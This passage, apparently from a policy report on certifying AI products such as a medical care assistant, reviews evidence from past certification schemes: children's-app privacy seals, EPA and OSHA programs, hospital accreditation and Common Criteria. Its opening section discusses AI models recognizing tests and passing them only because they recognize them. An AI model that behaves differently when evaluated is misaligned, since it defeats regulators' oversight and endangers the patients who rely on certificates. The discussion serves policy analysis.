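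| Product recognizes the test | Effective only if the test resembles ordinary use | Effective only if the re-check resembles ordinary use | Effective |
| Developer keeps only its luckiest result | Little help | Effective, because a new test removes the luck | Effective |

Tests of AI are hard to keep secret. Many models run on their developers' own computers, so a developer may see the questions as soon as an IVO asks them. The IVO could buy access anonymously and mix its questions with ordinary use, much as the West Virginia researchers tested cars that anyone could buy. The test also has to seem genuine to the model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test setting that the models could not reliably tell from real use. Later models may recognize the same setting, so an IVO would have to keep improving it.

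Random re-checks are more likely to catch an IVO that cheats often than one that cheats once. If a regulator repeats 20% of an IVO's examinations and the IVO has falsified 10 of them, the regulator has an 89% chance of selecting at least one false result. If the IVO has falsified only one, the chance is 20%. The penalty has to make up for the cheating that goes undetected. An IVO that earns $100,000 by passing an unsafe product would need to lose more than $500,000 when caught, assuming that a re-check always detects the problem. Losing its license could easily cost an IVO that much.

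Field data would have exposed Volkswagen's software at once, and it suits products that many people use. Suppose the care assistant recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 10,000 conversations. A reviewer who compares its advice with patients' prescriptions would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding even one such error. If 10,000 patients use the assistant once a day, they will produce that many in three days. The reviewer would need access to medical records, with privacy protections, and would find errors only after patients had received the bad advice.

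Regulators still need simulated tests, even though a model may recognize them, because field data on rare disasters comes too late. Nobody should wait for several successful attacks on real software projects to measure how often a model attempts them. Failing a simulated test is stronger evidence than passing one, since a model might pass only because it recognized the test.

Who holds the field data also matters, because a developer with the only records of the care assistant's conversations has the same reason to present them favorably as a factory that chooses its own auditor. Lawsuits are one way to obtain those records, since a court can order the company to hand them over. A certificate that brings immunity would remove that source of evidence, even for products that had learned to pass the test.

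## Safety records of certified and uncertified organizations

For many organizations that received regulatory relief in return for certification, there are records of injuries, pollution or patient deaths that can be compared with those of uncertified organizations. The researchers in Gujarat assigned their new audit system at random, but these organizations chose whether to apply for certification, so the certified and uncertified groups may have differed from the start.

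### How a useless certificate can look effective

Suppose 100 developers sell AI care assistants, each to the same number of patients. Fifty are careful, and their assistants cause 1 serious overdose a year for every 10,000 patients. The other fifty are careless, and their assistants cause 5. A certifier offers a certificate that requires only paperwork and changes nobody's product. The careful developers already keep good records, so 40 of them apply, along with 10 of the careless ones. Every applicant passes.

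| Group | Careful developers | Careless developers | Overdoses per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 40 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Uncertified | 10 | 40 | 4.2 |

Certified assistants cause less than half as many overdoses as uncertified ones, although the certificate prevented none of them.

Selection can also hide a real benefit. Suppose that 40 careless developers and 10 careful ones apply for a better certificate, which halves the careless applicants' overdose rate from 5 to 2.5. The average among certified developers falls from 4.2 to 2.2, a reduction of nearly half. But the uncertified developers are mostly careful and average 1.8, so the certified assistants still look more dangerous.

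Researchers can reduce the problem by following the same firms before and after certification, and checking whether uncertified firms changed over the same period. They can also match each certified firm with an uncertified one of similar size, industry and past record. Matching only accounts for recorded characteristics, and databases rarely include managers' attitudes to safety.

Some programs create a selection effect through their admission rules. If a program admits only firms with fewer injuries than average, its members will have better safety records than average before the program has any effect on them.

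### Children's apps with a privacy certificate

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires websites and apps for children under 13 to obtain a parent's consent before collecting personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law and approves private organizations to certify companies under a "safe harbor" program. The FTC treats certified companies as complying with its rule. In most circumstances, according to the FTC, the certifier's own reviews and discipline replace a formal government investigation. To be approved, a certifier must have guidelines that protect children at least as well as the rule does, and it must independently assess whether its members follow them.

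*Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018) tested whether certified apps treated children's data better. The study ran 5,855 popular free Android apps from Google's family program for about ten minutes each, while software tapped the screen at random. The phones were modified to record what personal data each app used and where it sent it. Random taps cannot supply a parent's verified consent, so a child could have triggered the same transmissions. The study compared 237 certified apps with the full set.

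| What the app did | Certified apps | All tested apps |
|---|---|---|
| Sent location or contact details without consent | 10.1% | 4.8% |
| Sent GPS coordinates | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Sent the owner's email address | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Collected details of the Wi-Fi network, which can reveal location | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Sent identifiers to a service that bans its use in children's apps | 32.9% | 18.8% |
| Sent identifiers or other personal data without encryption | 32.5% | 40.0% |

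Certified children's apps did somewhat better than uncertified ones on encryption, about the same on two measures and worse on the other three. Reyes and colleagues concluded that the certified apps were not appreciably better on privacy and might be worse.

The rate varied widely between certifiers. TRUSTe, a privacy company, had certified only 24 of the apps, but 10 of those sent location or contact details. The 24 apps came from seven companies, so one or two bad developers might account for much of this result. Of the other 213 certified apps, 14 (6.6%) sent such details, which is much closer to the figure for all apps. The Children's Advertising Review Unit and the Entertainment Software Rating Board had certified 109 apps between them, and only 2 of those did. Yet all seven certifiers could offer their clients the same relief from the FTC.

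The study is weak evidence that certification caused harm. The law has exemptions, so some of the transmissions may have been legal. Only two of the seven certifiers published a list of their clients, so Reyes and colleagues had to find the other certifiers' clients by searching for seals and mentions in privacy policies. The study also has no record of how the certified apps behaved before certification. Perhaps developers who relied heavily on advertising were the most likely to seek a certificate, and their apps would have sent even more data without one.

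The study is better evidence that certifiers missed problems they could have checked for, since eight phones were enough to test about 1,000 apps a day. Reyes and colleagues suspected that many developers broke the rules by accident because they did not understand the advertising code in their apps. A certifier that ran the finished app could have alerted them to the violations. But some certifiers reviewed a developer's general practices and then treated all its apps as certified, so certifying an organization can end up replacing tests of its products.

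The FTC removed a certifier for the first time in 2021, about two decades after the program began. It warned Aristotle International early that year that the company might not be monitoring its members properly. According to the FTC, Aristotle's response was inadequate, and the company withdrew in June after staff said they would recommend revoking its approval. Samuel Levine, a senior FTC official, said there was a "clear conflict of interest" when companies fund the organizations that police them.

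Aristotle denied ever failing to follow the standards. In MLex's *Aristotle International says it respected COPPA privacy rules* (2021), it said it withdrew for business reasons, because it had only two clients left. A rival certifier, PRIVO, supported the removal but lobbied Congress to keep the safe harbor program, arguing that some certifiers were better than others. The 2018 test would not have singled out Aristotle, because it included only one app that Aristotle had certified, and that app sent no location or contact details.

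A 2025 rule change should make the program easier for outsiders to check. It requires certifiers to publish their membership lists and give the FTC more information. Mondaq's *FTC Finally Publishes Amended COPPA Rule* (2025) gives their compliance deadline as October 22, 2025. With complete lists, researchers could follow the same apps before and after certification.

### Factories that the EPA called top performers

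The EPA ran its National Environmental Performance Track from 2000 to 2009. Members became a low priority for routine federal inspections. They could also submit some air pollution reports less often, and members that produced large amounts of hazardous waste could store it for two or three times the usual period. The EPA described members as top environmental performers and let them fly a Performance Track flag.

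*Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014), which the EPA partly funded, examined whether the members deserved that description. To join, a facility needed a system for managing its environmental effects, a good record of obeying the law, and a plan for informing its neighbors. It also had to show past improvements and commit to new ones beyond legal requirements. The EPA checked enforcement records and read a 29-page application, but did not visit facilities before admitting them. It accepted 783 of 1,044 applications, often after helping applicants correct their forms.

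In 2003 the EPA visited 24 members and judged that 15 had substandard management systems, which the forms had not shown. At the time, facilities could audit those systems themselves. The EPA then began to require an independent audit, and the problems became less common. This is some of the more encouraging evidence for outside examiners, although it concerns the quality of management systems and not the amount of pollution.

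The application did not cover how a facility compared with others in its industry, so the EPA could not identify top performers. The agency's inspector general later made a rough comparison using randomly chosen members. Of 27 members with data on toxic releases, 22 released less than their industry's average. On legal compliance, 22 of 35 did better than average. An EPA official replied that the results confirmed that members led their peers. But a facility can beat the average without being near the top, and more than a third of the members had worse compliance records than the average firm.

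Another comparison was less favorable. Consultants ranked 129 members by the estimated health risk from their toxic releases, which depends on how poisonous the chemicals are and how many people live nearby. About 64% of the members fell in the riskier half of all facilities that reported releases. The ranking did not adjust for facility size, so a large, well-run chemical plant in a city could rank worse than a small, badly run one in the countryside.

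For a fairer comparison, the researchers matched five members with five facilities that had never applied. The facilities in each pair belonged to the same narrow industry and had similar numbers of employees, legal records and surrounding communities. All ten had gone at least two years without a recorded violation, and nine had reduced their toxic releases.

Interviews with the environmental managers revealed no important difference in performance between member facilities and the others, but the managers had different attitudes to publicity. Those at member facilities wanted recognition and good relationships with regulators, and some expected those relationships to help if a minor violation came to light. Managers at the other facilities saw little value in advertising their environmental work. Five pairs of facilities are too few to support a firm conclusion about pollution. But a survey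 with 678 responses also found that applicants differed from other facilities in their contact with the public. For example, 23% of applicants sold only to consumers, compared with 10% of other facilities. Coglianese and Nash concluded that the program had attracted "extroverts" more than leaders.

AI developers may seek certification for reasons that have little to do with how safe their products are. A developer that wants hospitals and legislators to notice its care assistant has a reason to get it certified whether or not it is safer than average. Comparing the safety records of certified and uncertified assistants might then reveal more about the companies' marketing than about the effect of certification.

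The EPA defended Performance Track by pointing to the environmental improvements that members reported. The inspector general found that only 2 of 30 members had met all their commitments, but the EPA answered that many of the commitments were deliberately ambitious and that members had met over half of the total. Neither figure shows what the program achieved. Many commitments involved using less energy or water or producing less waste, all of which can save money, so nonmembers had the same reason to make those changes. In 2008 Lisa Jackson called it a "window-dressing" program, and she closed it the following year after becoming head of the EPA.

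### Workplaces excused from routine inspections

The EPA modeled Performance Track on the Voluntary Protection Programs, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set up in 1982. Members are exempt from routine inspections, but OSHA still inspects them after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint.

OSHA's entry test was much more demanding than the EPA's. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) describes an initial visit of about four days by three to five people, who interviewed staff, walked through the site and checked its injury records. Some of these reviewers were volunteers from companies already in the program. Applicants also needed a working safety system, no recent willful violations and an injury rate below their industry's average. After a 2008 change, they could use the industry average from any one of the previous three years, so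 they could choose the highest.

OSHA officials said members' injury rates were about 50% below their industry averages and called this the best measure of the program's success. But because OSHA admitted only sites with below-average rates, some of that gap existed before they joined. OSHA had not compared members with similar sites outside the program. It had paid the polling company Gallup to study the effect of membership, but GAO judged the study's findings unreliable because only 34% of sites completed the questionnaire, nobody checked their answers, and the study ignored other possible causes of lower injury rates.

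The injury figures were also doubtful. In a random sample of member sites, GAO found that 35% of those it had data for had reported injury rates that differed from the rates OSHA recorded on its visits. One site had reported no injuries when its actual rate was 1.7 per 100 full-time workers. Some employees told GAO that managers used the program's targets to discourage workers from reporting injuries. If this was common, membership could have reduced the recorded injury rate without preventing any injuries.

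Even on the reported figures, 12% of sites had at least one three-year average rate above their industry's average. One site had a rate of 10.0, compared with an industry average of 2.4. Another had been above its industry's average for at least four earlier years and still held Star status, the program's highest level.

GAO also found that 32 workers died at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008. Five sites then left the program voluntarily, OSHA put five on conditional membership for a year, and it had not yet reviewed three because investigations were continuing. OSHA let the other 17 stay in the program until their next scheduled review. One of these had three separate fatal accidents. Another kept its Star status after inspectors found seven serious violations connected with a death.

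These cases are evidence that OSHA was slow to withdraw a certificate, but not that members were unusually dangerous. If the sites employed about half a million people on average during the period, the death rate was roughly 1 per 100,000 workers a year, compared with about 4 nationally. This comparison has the same selection effect as the injury rates, because the program had many post offices and chemical plants, while the national figure includes logging and fishing.

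OSHA agreed to keep better records and supervise its regional offices more closely, and its acting head sent them instructions in August 2009 (Barab 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*). The members' association also supported GAO's recommendations and said that OSHA needed proper funding to carry them out (EHS Today, *VPPPA Supports GAO Recommendations for VPP*). The program had grown from 1,039 sites to 2,174 in five years, and several of OSHA's regional managers had told GAO that they lacked the resources to expand it further.

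OSHA's head office set yearly targets for new members, which gave its regional offices a reason to admit sites and left them little time to recheck those already admitted. A state that judged its AI scheme by the number of certified products would give certifiers a similar incentive to approve products, in addition to the fees clients pay them.

The wider research on voluntary environmental programs is only slightly more favorable. Coglianese and Nash, in *Motivating without Mandates*, report that studies that detect an effect generally find a small one. The most effective programs seem to depend on pressure from communities and the threat of regulation. If that is also true of AI, liability relief could weaken a certification scheme by removing one of the threats that make companies take it seriously.

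### Hospitals that choose a private examiner

To receive payments from Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, a hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions. It can show this through an inspection by a state agency, or it can pay an approved private organization, the largest of which is the Joint Commission, to inspect it. A hospital that passes the private inspection is accredited and can generally skip the routine state inspection, because the private one replaces it.

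*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had examined. It used Medicare records for patients aged 65 and over who had one of 15 common medical conditions or one of six types of surgery.

Among patients with the medical conditions studied, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at hospitals examined by state agencies. The difference did not meet the study's standard for statistical significance. Slightly fewer patients had to return within 30 days at accredited hospitals (22.4%) than at state-examined ones (23.2%). Death rates after surgery were the same, and patients rated their experience slightly higher at the state-examined hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by other private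 organizations.

These small differences are more surprising given which hospitals are accredited. Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, said that large, wealthy hospitals were more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation and that people expected them to have better results (Advisory Board, 2018). If size and wealth helped patients, accredited hospitals should have done better even if accreditation itself had no effect.

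But the study did not compare examined hospitals with unexamined ones, so its results could mean that private and state examiners are about equally useful or that neither helps much. For AI policy, the study bears on who should do the examining, and it gives little reason to expect private certifiers to do better or worse than a competent public agency.

Pellegrini (2019), in a column for the American College of Surgeons, argued that the study had used the wrong measures and that researchers should study the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. He cited a review in which 135 of 170 studies with statistical analysis favored accreditation or certification, and only four had negative results. One study cannot settle the matter, but counting studies gives weak comparisons the same weight as strong ones. If many of the 170 compared well-funded accredited hospitals with poorer ones, they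 could share the same selection effect.

The choice of measure may also explain part of the disagreement. AHRQ PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (2018) notes earlier findings that Joint Commission hospitals had improved on quality-of-care measures. Such measures often record whether staff followed a recommended step, such as giving the right drug on arrival. A hospital can follow more recommended steps without a noticeable fall in deaths, particularly if the certifier chose steps that are easy to count.

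Another study avoided the selection problem by comparing hospitals with themselves. Barnett, Olenski and Jena studied 1,984 hospitals that received unannounced Joint Commission visits between 2008 and 2012. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (2018), they compared patients admitted during the visits with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. About 7.0% of patients admitted during a visit died within 30 days, compared with 7.2% of the others. The difference is small, but it is hard to attribute to richer hospitals or healthier towns, since each hospital contributed patients to both groups.

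Staff probably took more care while examiners were in the building and relaxed afterwards. This is good evidence that an examination can affect safety, but the effect may not last. An AI developer might likewise answer complaints about its care assistant faster during a certifier's visit. Ohio's HB 628 would require certifiers to monitor continuously, which could make the improvement last longer if they checked often enough.

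### Certificates without regulatory relief

The history of the TRUSTe privacy seal suggests that a certification program can attract companies that aren't serious about improving, even when it offers no legal reward and so gives them less reason to apply. Websites paid for the seal to reassure visitors, and this could be most valuable to sites that gave visitors reason to worry.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman compared websites that held the TRUSTe seal with uncertified ones, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as harmful downloads and unwanted email. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely as uncertified sites to be untrustworthy. The difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites, so it did not arise simply because harmless personal pages seldom bought seals.

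Edelman attributed this to adverse selection: TRUSTe asked little of applicants, so bad sites could easily obtain its seal. He did not find this pattern for the Better Business Bureau's privacy seal, which had stricter requirements. The comparison cannot show that the TRUSTe seal made any website worse, and SiteAdvisor's ratings covered more than privacy. Still, the contrast suggests that strict entry requirements can keep the worst applicants out. The later test of children's apps, in which TRUSTe's clients did worst and those of some other certifiers did well, is consistent with this.

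TRUSTe told the public that it reexamined every certified company each year, but in 2014 the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. Its clients had kept displaying the seal, and visitors had no way to know which companies had been reviewed recently. The same could happen with an AI certificate that reduced liability, and an injured patient might also lose her claim because of a lapsed review.

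The most favorable evidence for certifying organizations comes from ISO 9001, an international quality management standard. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 California companies, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and average pay than surviving non-adopters.

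The safety results were weaker. Injury rates fell slightly among adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not fall. This is plausible for a standard that requires companies to work consistently and keep records, and was not designed mainly to prevent accidents. Matching also doesn't establish that certification caused the growth. A company might adopt ISO 9001 because a large new customer demands it, and that customer's orders would explain the extra sales and jobs.

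The study is still stronger than a simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms because it started with similar companies and followed them afterwards. Supporters of organization certificates can cite it as a reason to expect better-run businesses, but not safer advice from a care assistant.

### Whether people trust labels that deserve it

Supporters of certification expect customers to reward certified products, so a label needs to affect what people buy or use. Scharowski and colleagues, in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), tested this with 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people. A certification label increased survey participants' trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, with a larger effect in high-stakes situations than in low-stakes ones.

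The interviews suggested that people thought a label could ease worries about privacy and data handling, but would do less to reduce doubts about how well a system performed. For an AI medical assistant, performance is the more urgent concern, because a wrong dose can injure a patient even if the developer protects her data.

A survey also cannot show how people act when they have something to lose. *The Value of Privacy Assurance* (Hui, Teo and Lee, 2007) reports an experiment on real visitors to a company's website, who did not know they were being tested. A written privacy statement made more visitors willing to give personal information, but a privacy seal did not. People may therefore say they trust a label without letting it change what they do. This is uncertain because the survey concerned AI, while the experiment used an ordinary website more than 15 years earlier.

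Neither study tested whether trust followed quality. Researchers could test this with two care assistants, one that gives a dangerous dose in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and one that does so in 10 of every 10,000. Half of each assistant's users would see it with a label and half without, and the patients would be simulated so that nobody could be hurt. If the label raised trust in both assistants equally, it would not be helping users choose the safer product. The researchers could then test whether users can tell a strict certifier's label from a lenient one's.

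Edelman's results suggest that ordinary users would find this comparison difficult. A visitor to a website could see TRUSTe's seal but not its entry requirements or the annual reviews it had skipped. Certifiers could make the comparison easier by publishing how often their certified products later failed, as hospitals publish death rates. Without such figures, a label might make a patient less likely to question a tenfold dose, leaving her worse off than if the assistant had no label.

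## Common Criteria: what security certificates covered and what they missed

Common Criteria is an international standard for examining the security of computer products, from operating systems to the chips in bank cards. It is used to certify products, unlike the schemes for hospitals and workplaces. The vendor's claims are public, so when a flaw is found later, outsiders can check whether the examination should have found it.

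Common Criteria certification gives vendors access to markets, most importantly government, but does not reduce their liability if a customer sues. According to GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a federal policy has required US agencies since July 2002 to buy evaluated security products for systems that handle classified information or intelligence, with some exceptions.

### From the vendor's claims to a certificate

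The vendor first writes a security target, a document that describes what the laboratory will examine and how deeply, which threats the product should resist, and the conditions in which customers will use it. The vendor can write its own requirements or adopt a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product.

The vendor then chooses an accredited laboratory and negotiates a price. The United States had ten such laboratories in 2006, and vendors took about six months on average to prepare the paperwork before testing. The laboratory studies the documents, tests the security features and reports any faults to the vendor. The whole process can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023).

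A government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. In the United States, that body is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), managed by the National Security Agency (NSA). Other countries then accept the certificate without repeating the examination. By 2006, 22 countries had agreed to do this for the first four of the scheme's seven levels, although only nine issued certificates themselves.

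Under an earlier American scheme, the NSA examined products itself. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) calls the Common Criteria arrangement a clear conflict of interest. The government review is meant to counter that conflict, and a laboratory that does poor work can lose its license. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost one, and reported that strict laboratories complained of losing business. Officials may have corrected weak laboratories in other ways, and neither observation measures the effect of the conflict, as the Gujarat trial did for pollution auditors.

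### What an assurance level measures

The vendor chooses one of seven evaluation assurance levels. GAO's summary describes them roughly as follows.

| Level | What the laboratory tests | How far the examination goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functions | Independent tests against a specification, for products that face no serious threat |
| 2 | Structure | Low to moderate assurance |
| 3 | Development methods | Checks on some of the vendor's tests, and evidence that the vendor looked for obvious weaknesses |
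| 4 | Methods and design | An independent search for obvious weaknesses |
| 5 | Partly formal design | A search for weaknesses that a moderately capable attacker could use |
| 6 | Partly formal, verified design | A search for weaknesses that a highly capable attacker could use |
| 7 | Formal design | Independent confirmation of all the vendor's test results |

A higher level means that the laboratory examined the vendor's claims more deeply, not that the vendor claimed more. In an online discussion, Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, agreed with another participant that the level describes how rigorously the vendor followed certain processes, while the protection profile specifies what the product does (Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*).

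Suppose the developer of the AI care assistant claimed only that it reminds patients to consult a pharmacist. A laboratory could examine that reminder at level 7 without checking a dose. A rival assistant whose developer claimed that it catches tenfold dosing errors might be much safer, even if it were certified only at level 2.

Much of the examination also concerns how the vendor built the product. Janovsky and colleagues say the scheme's main assumption is that a correct development process will most likely produce a secure product. A product's certificate can therefore depend heavily on documents about the vendor's methods.

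### How assumptions narrowed the Windows 2000 certificate

Microsoft spent three years and millions of dollars getting a level 4 certificate for Windows 2000, which it received in October 2002 (Redmond Channel Partner, *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification*, 2002). Microsoft (2002) said the certificate covered "the broadest set of real world scenarios" of any operating system so far.

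The certificate applied to three editions of Windows 2000 with a particular service pack and one additional fix, according to Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation*. Microsoft had based its claims on the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which GAO describes as protecting against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. The profile covers networked computers only if the entire network follows the same rules and "resides within a single management domain", according to a passage quoted in TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005).

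An office network that one company fully controls could meet that condition, but a computer connected to the internet could not, because strangers can send it malicious files. The profile still described its environment as having "moderate" risk. Shapiro called that word very unfortunate and blamed a tendency toward "grade inflation" among people who feared that security assurance would seem impossibly difficult.

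Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, replied that people often overstate what an assurance level shows about a product's security. This defends the certificate's accuracy, since the assumptions were public, but it also means buyers who saw only "level 4" could easily misunderstand what they were getting.

Some evaluations have an even narrower scope. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose evaluation report stated that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network connection. They also mention anecdotal evidence that some vendors deliberately limit the scope instead of fixing weaknesses.

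A certificate can also leave out the part of the product that matters most to its users. Murdoch and colleagues give an example from FIPS 140, a related American standard. The IBM 4758, a device that protects banks' secret keys, earned the standard's highest level for its physical protection and basic cryptography. The evaluation did not include the software that decided which keys a user could extract. In 2001, an attack on that software released the keys after about two days of computing, without breaking into the hardware.

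The care assistant's developer could similarly assume that a nurse checks every dose. The certificate might be accurate, but a patient alone at home could learn almost nothing from it about her safety. If the certificate also reduced liability, who benefited from the assumption would depend on the law's wording. Under Ohio's HB 628, a court might decide that an overdose with no nurse present fell outside the verified risk, but the bill is unclear on this.

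### Payment terminals that never got a certificate

Murdoch and colleagues also examined the Ingenico i3300, a terminal where shoppers insert a bank card and type their PIN. The relevant protection profile required a terminal to detect or resist any added device that could record PINs. But a criminal could cut a small hole in the i3300's case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. A compartment at the back had room for the recording device. Criminals were already carrying out similar attacks.

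The terminal was advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it under a scheme run by APACS, which represented British banks, but no government body had reviewed the laboratory's work or issued a certificate. APACS called such terminals "evaluated" instead of "certified", a distinction few shopkeepers would notice. Murdoch and colleagues could not find out which laboratory it was or obtain its report.

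This case is therefore weak evidence against the full Common Criteria process, but better evidence for the government review that APACS left out, because officials can't threaten a laboratory's license if they don't know its name. A state that reduced liability for "verified" AI products would also need to stop developers from using similar words for weaker examinations.

Banks also used certification against customers who denied having made a payment. They asked courts to rely on it as evidence that the bank was right, often without disclosing the reports. The customer's experts then could not find out what the examination had left out. The same problem could arise under California's SB 813, which makes an AI audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit. An injured patient would need the full report, including its assumptions, to challenge that evidence properly.

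### Flaws that laboratories found

The best argument for Common Criteria is that it leads vendors to fix their products. NIAP officials told GAO that evaluations found software flaws in nearly all products and led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory found documentation faults in all 90 products it examined. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluations had improved their development process, which could also benefit products they never submitted.

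GAO could not tell how much these improvements mattered. NIAP had not collected data on flaws and fixes, partly because laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with vendors. Most of the evidence came from people with an interest in the program. Vendors could also remove a flawed feature from the evaluation and leave it in the product. GAO recommended that NIAP consider collecting data on its effectiveness, and the Defense Department replied that it had begun to do so.

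Of the 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported some benefit, most often help in choosing what to buy. But ten complained that the products on the approved list were not the latest versions. NIAP also lacked reviewers. It lost about ten in 2005, and each replacement needed one to two years of training. By early 2006, 142 products were in evaluation. A state that wants to check AI certifiers' work could face a similar shortage of qualified staff.

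The testing laboratory atsec (2006) responded that the problems GAO had identified could be reduced and that its own evaluations already addressed some of them. Shapiro, a leading critic of the scheme, called it "sound" in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007). He thought evaluation was no worse than other kinds of inspection, but not worth its cost.

### Why counts of known flaws can mislead

Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure the security of certified products directly. In their sec-certs project, they collected the public records of 5,356 certificates and used software to match the products to the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of published security flaws. They linked 362 certificates, about 7%, to at least one flaw.

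That percentage is weak evidence of how many certified products were insecure. The software could match only 684 certificates to any product named in the database, and the 362 with known flaws are more than half of those. But that share is probably too high, since many products enter the database because someone has found a flaw in them. Also, about one in ten of the matches the researchers checked was wrong.

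Products with higher assurance levels did not have noticeably fewer published flaws. The correlation was −0.02, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means flaws always decrease as the level rises. But their flaws were less severe on average, with a correlation of −0.28. The correlation with severity was slightly stronger for some individual requirements, including deeper vulnerability testing (−0.34).

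This is encouraging for supporters of deeper examinations, because one severe flaw can do more damage than many minor ones. But it could be a selection effect, since vendors may seek higher levels for simpler products. The study also did not compare the certified products with similar uncertified ones, although the most common types of flaw resembled those in open-source software.

The number of published flaws also depends on how many people look for them. Suppose a popular firewall has 50 flaws, and researchers find and publish 20. A less popular firewall has 100 flaws, but few researchers examine it, and they find and publish only 2. The safer firewall then has ten times as many published flaws.

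Reporting habits cause a similar problem. The smart card industry seldom uses the national database, and Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct flaws in it that affected certified smart cards. They therefore left smart cards out of most of their analysis. A reader relying on the counts might have concluded that smart card chips were exceptionally safe.

About 59% of the flaws became public after the products were certified. The other 41% were already public, but the certified versions may have included fixes. One product, however, was certified with three publicly known flaws that its vendor took another three years to fix.

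### ROCA and EUCLEAK

In October 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in software that the German company Infineon supplied with its security chips. The software generated keys for RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and it is secure only if nobody can work out those primes. Infineon's software chose primes with a pattern that made this much easier, so an attacker could find them with only the public key and enough computing power.

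*Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) reports the discoverers' estimate that one processor could break a key of the common 2,048-bit size in less than 100 years. Ten thousand processors could do that work in under four days. The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified at level 5 with additional requirements, according to *Public disclosure*, published by the discoverers' research group, CRoCS.

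Estonia's national identity cards contained an affected chip. An Austrian company warned EU countries in June 2017, but it named only two products, neither of them Estonia's card. The Estonian government did not learn of the danger until September, shortly before elections in which citizens could vote online with the cards. Better links between certificates would have made the affected products easier to trace. Janovsky and colleagues later used sec-certs to connect 16 certificates to the flaw and find 119 more that referred to those products.

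EUCLEAK, disclosed in September 2024, affected a different part of Infineon's software. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, demonstrated it on a YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to prove their identity when they log in to websites. The device signs a message with a permanent secret key, d, and a fresh secret number, k. Part of the signature is

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

Here h is a number calculated from the message, r is the other part of the signature, and N is a fixed public number. Rearranging the equation gives

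d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

Anyone who learns k for a single signature can therefore calculate the permanent key and clone the device. The chip disguised k while calculating k⁻¹, but the time each step took still revealed information about k. Roche measured those times from the chip's electromagnetic emissions and used them to recover k.

The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations, all of which included one of the two most demanding grades of vulnerability testing. If each evaluation had an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it was about 0.02%. Either each evaluation was very unlikely to find the flaw, or the laboratories tended to miss the same things. Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually reexamines a product, which makes the second explanation more likely.

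EUCLEAK was also much harder to exploit than ROCA. An attacker needed technical skill, about €10,000 of equipment and several minutes with the device, and had to open its case. Roche advised that logging in with an affected YubiKey was still safer than logging in without any such device. Some German identity cards contained chips from the same family, but the cards were not vulnerable, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*. Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey, had replaced Infineon's software in new devices by May 2024, and Infineon had a working fix by July.

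Two famous failures show how one hidden flaw can spread through many certified products, though we cannot infer from them how often certified chips fail or how many attacks the examinations prevented. If 80 companies built care assistants on the same general-purpose AI model, a dosing error in that model could go undetected in 80 examinations that used similar tests. If each certificate brought liability relief, patients of all 80 companies could lose much of their legal protection because of the same mistake.

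### Shared requirements in the United States

The United States has since stopped letting vendors choose their own requirements and assurance level. NIAP now certifies products only against approved protection profiles, which specify the requirements and tests for each type of product. Since a similar change in 2014, members of the international agreement generally have to accept a certificate only if it follows a jointly developed profile or goes no higher than assurance level 2.

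Profiles had been available from the start, but vendors did not have to use them. In 2004, Jarvis observed that they had not become as popular as the scheme's founders probably expected, and that writing one took independent groups a lot of time and effort. Making profiles compulsory helps buyers compare products, makes it harder for a vendor to leave out an awkward feature, and gives laboratories less freedom to set an easy test.

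But a shared profile can also contain bad assumptions. The Windows 2000 certificate followed one, and that profile was the reason it covered only a limited range of threats. A new type of product may also have to wait until someone writes a profile for it, which could be a serious problem for AI.

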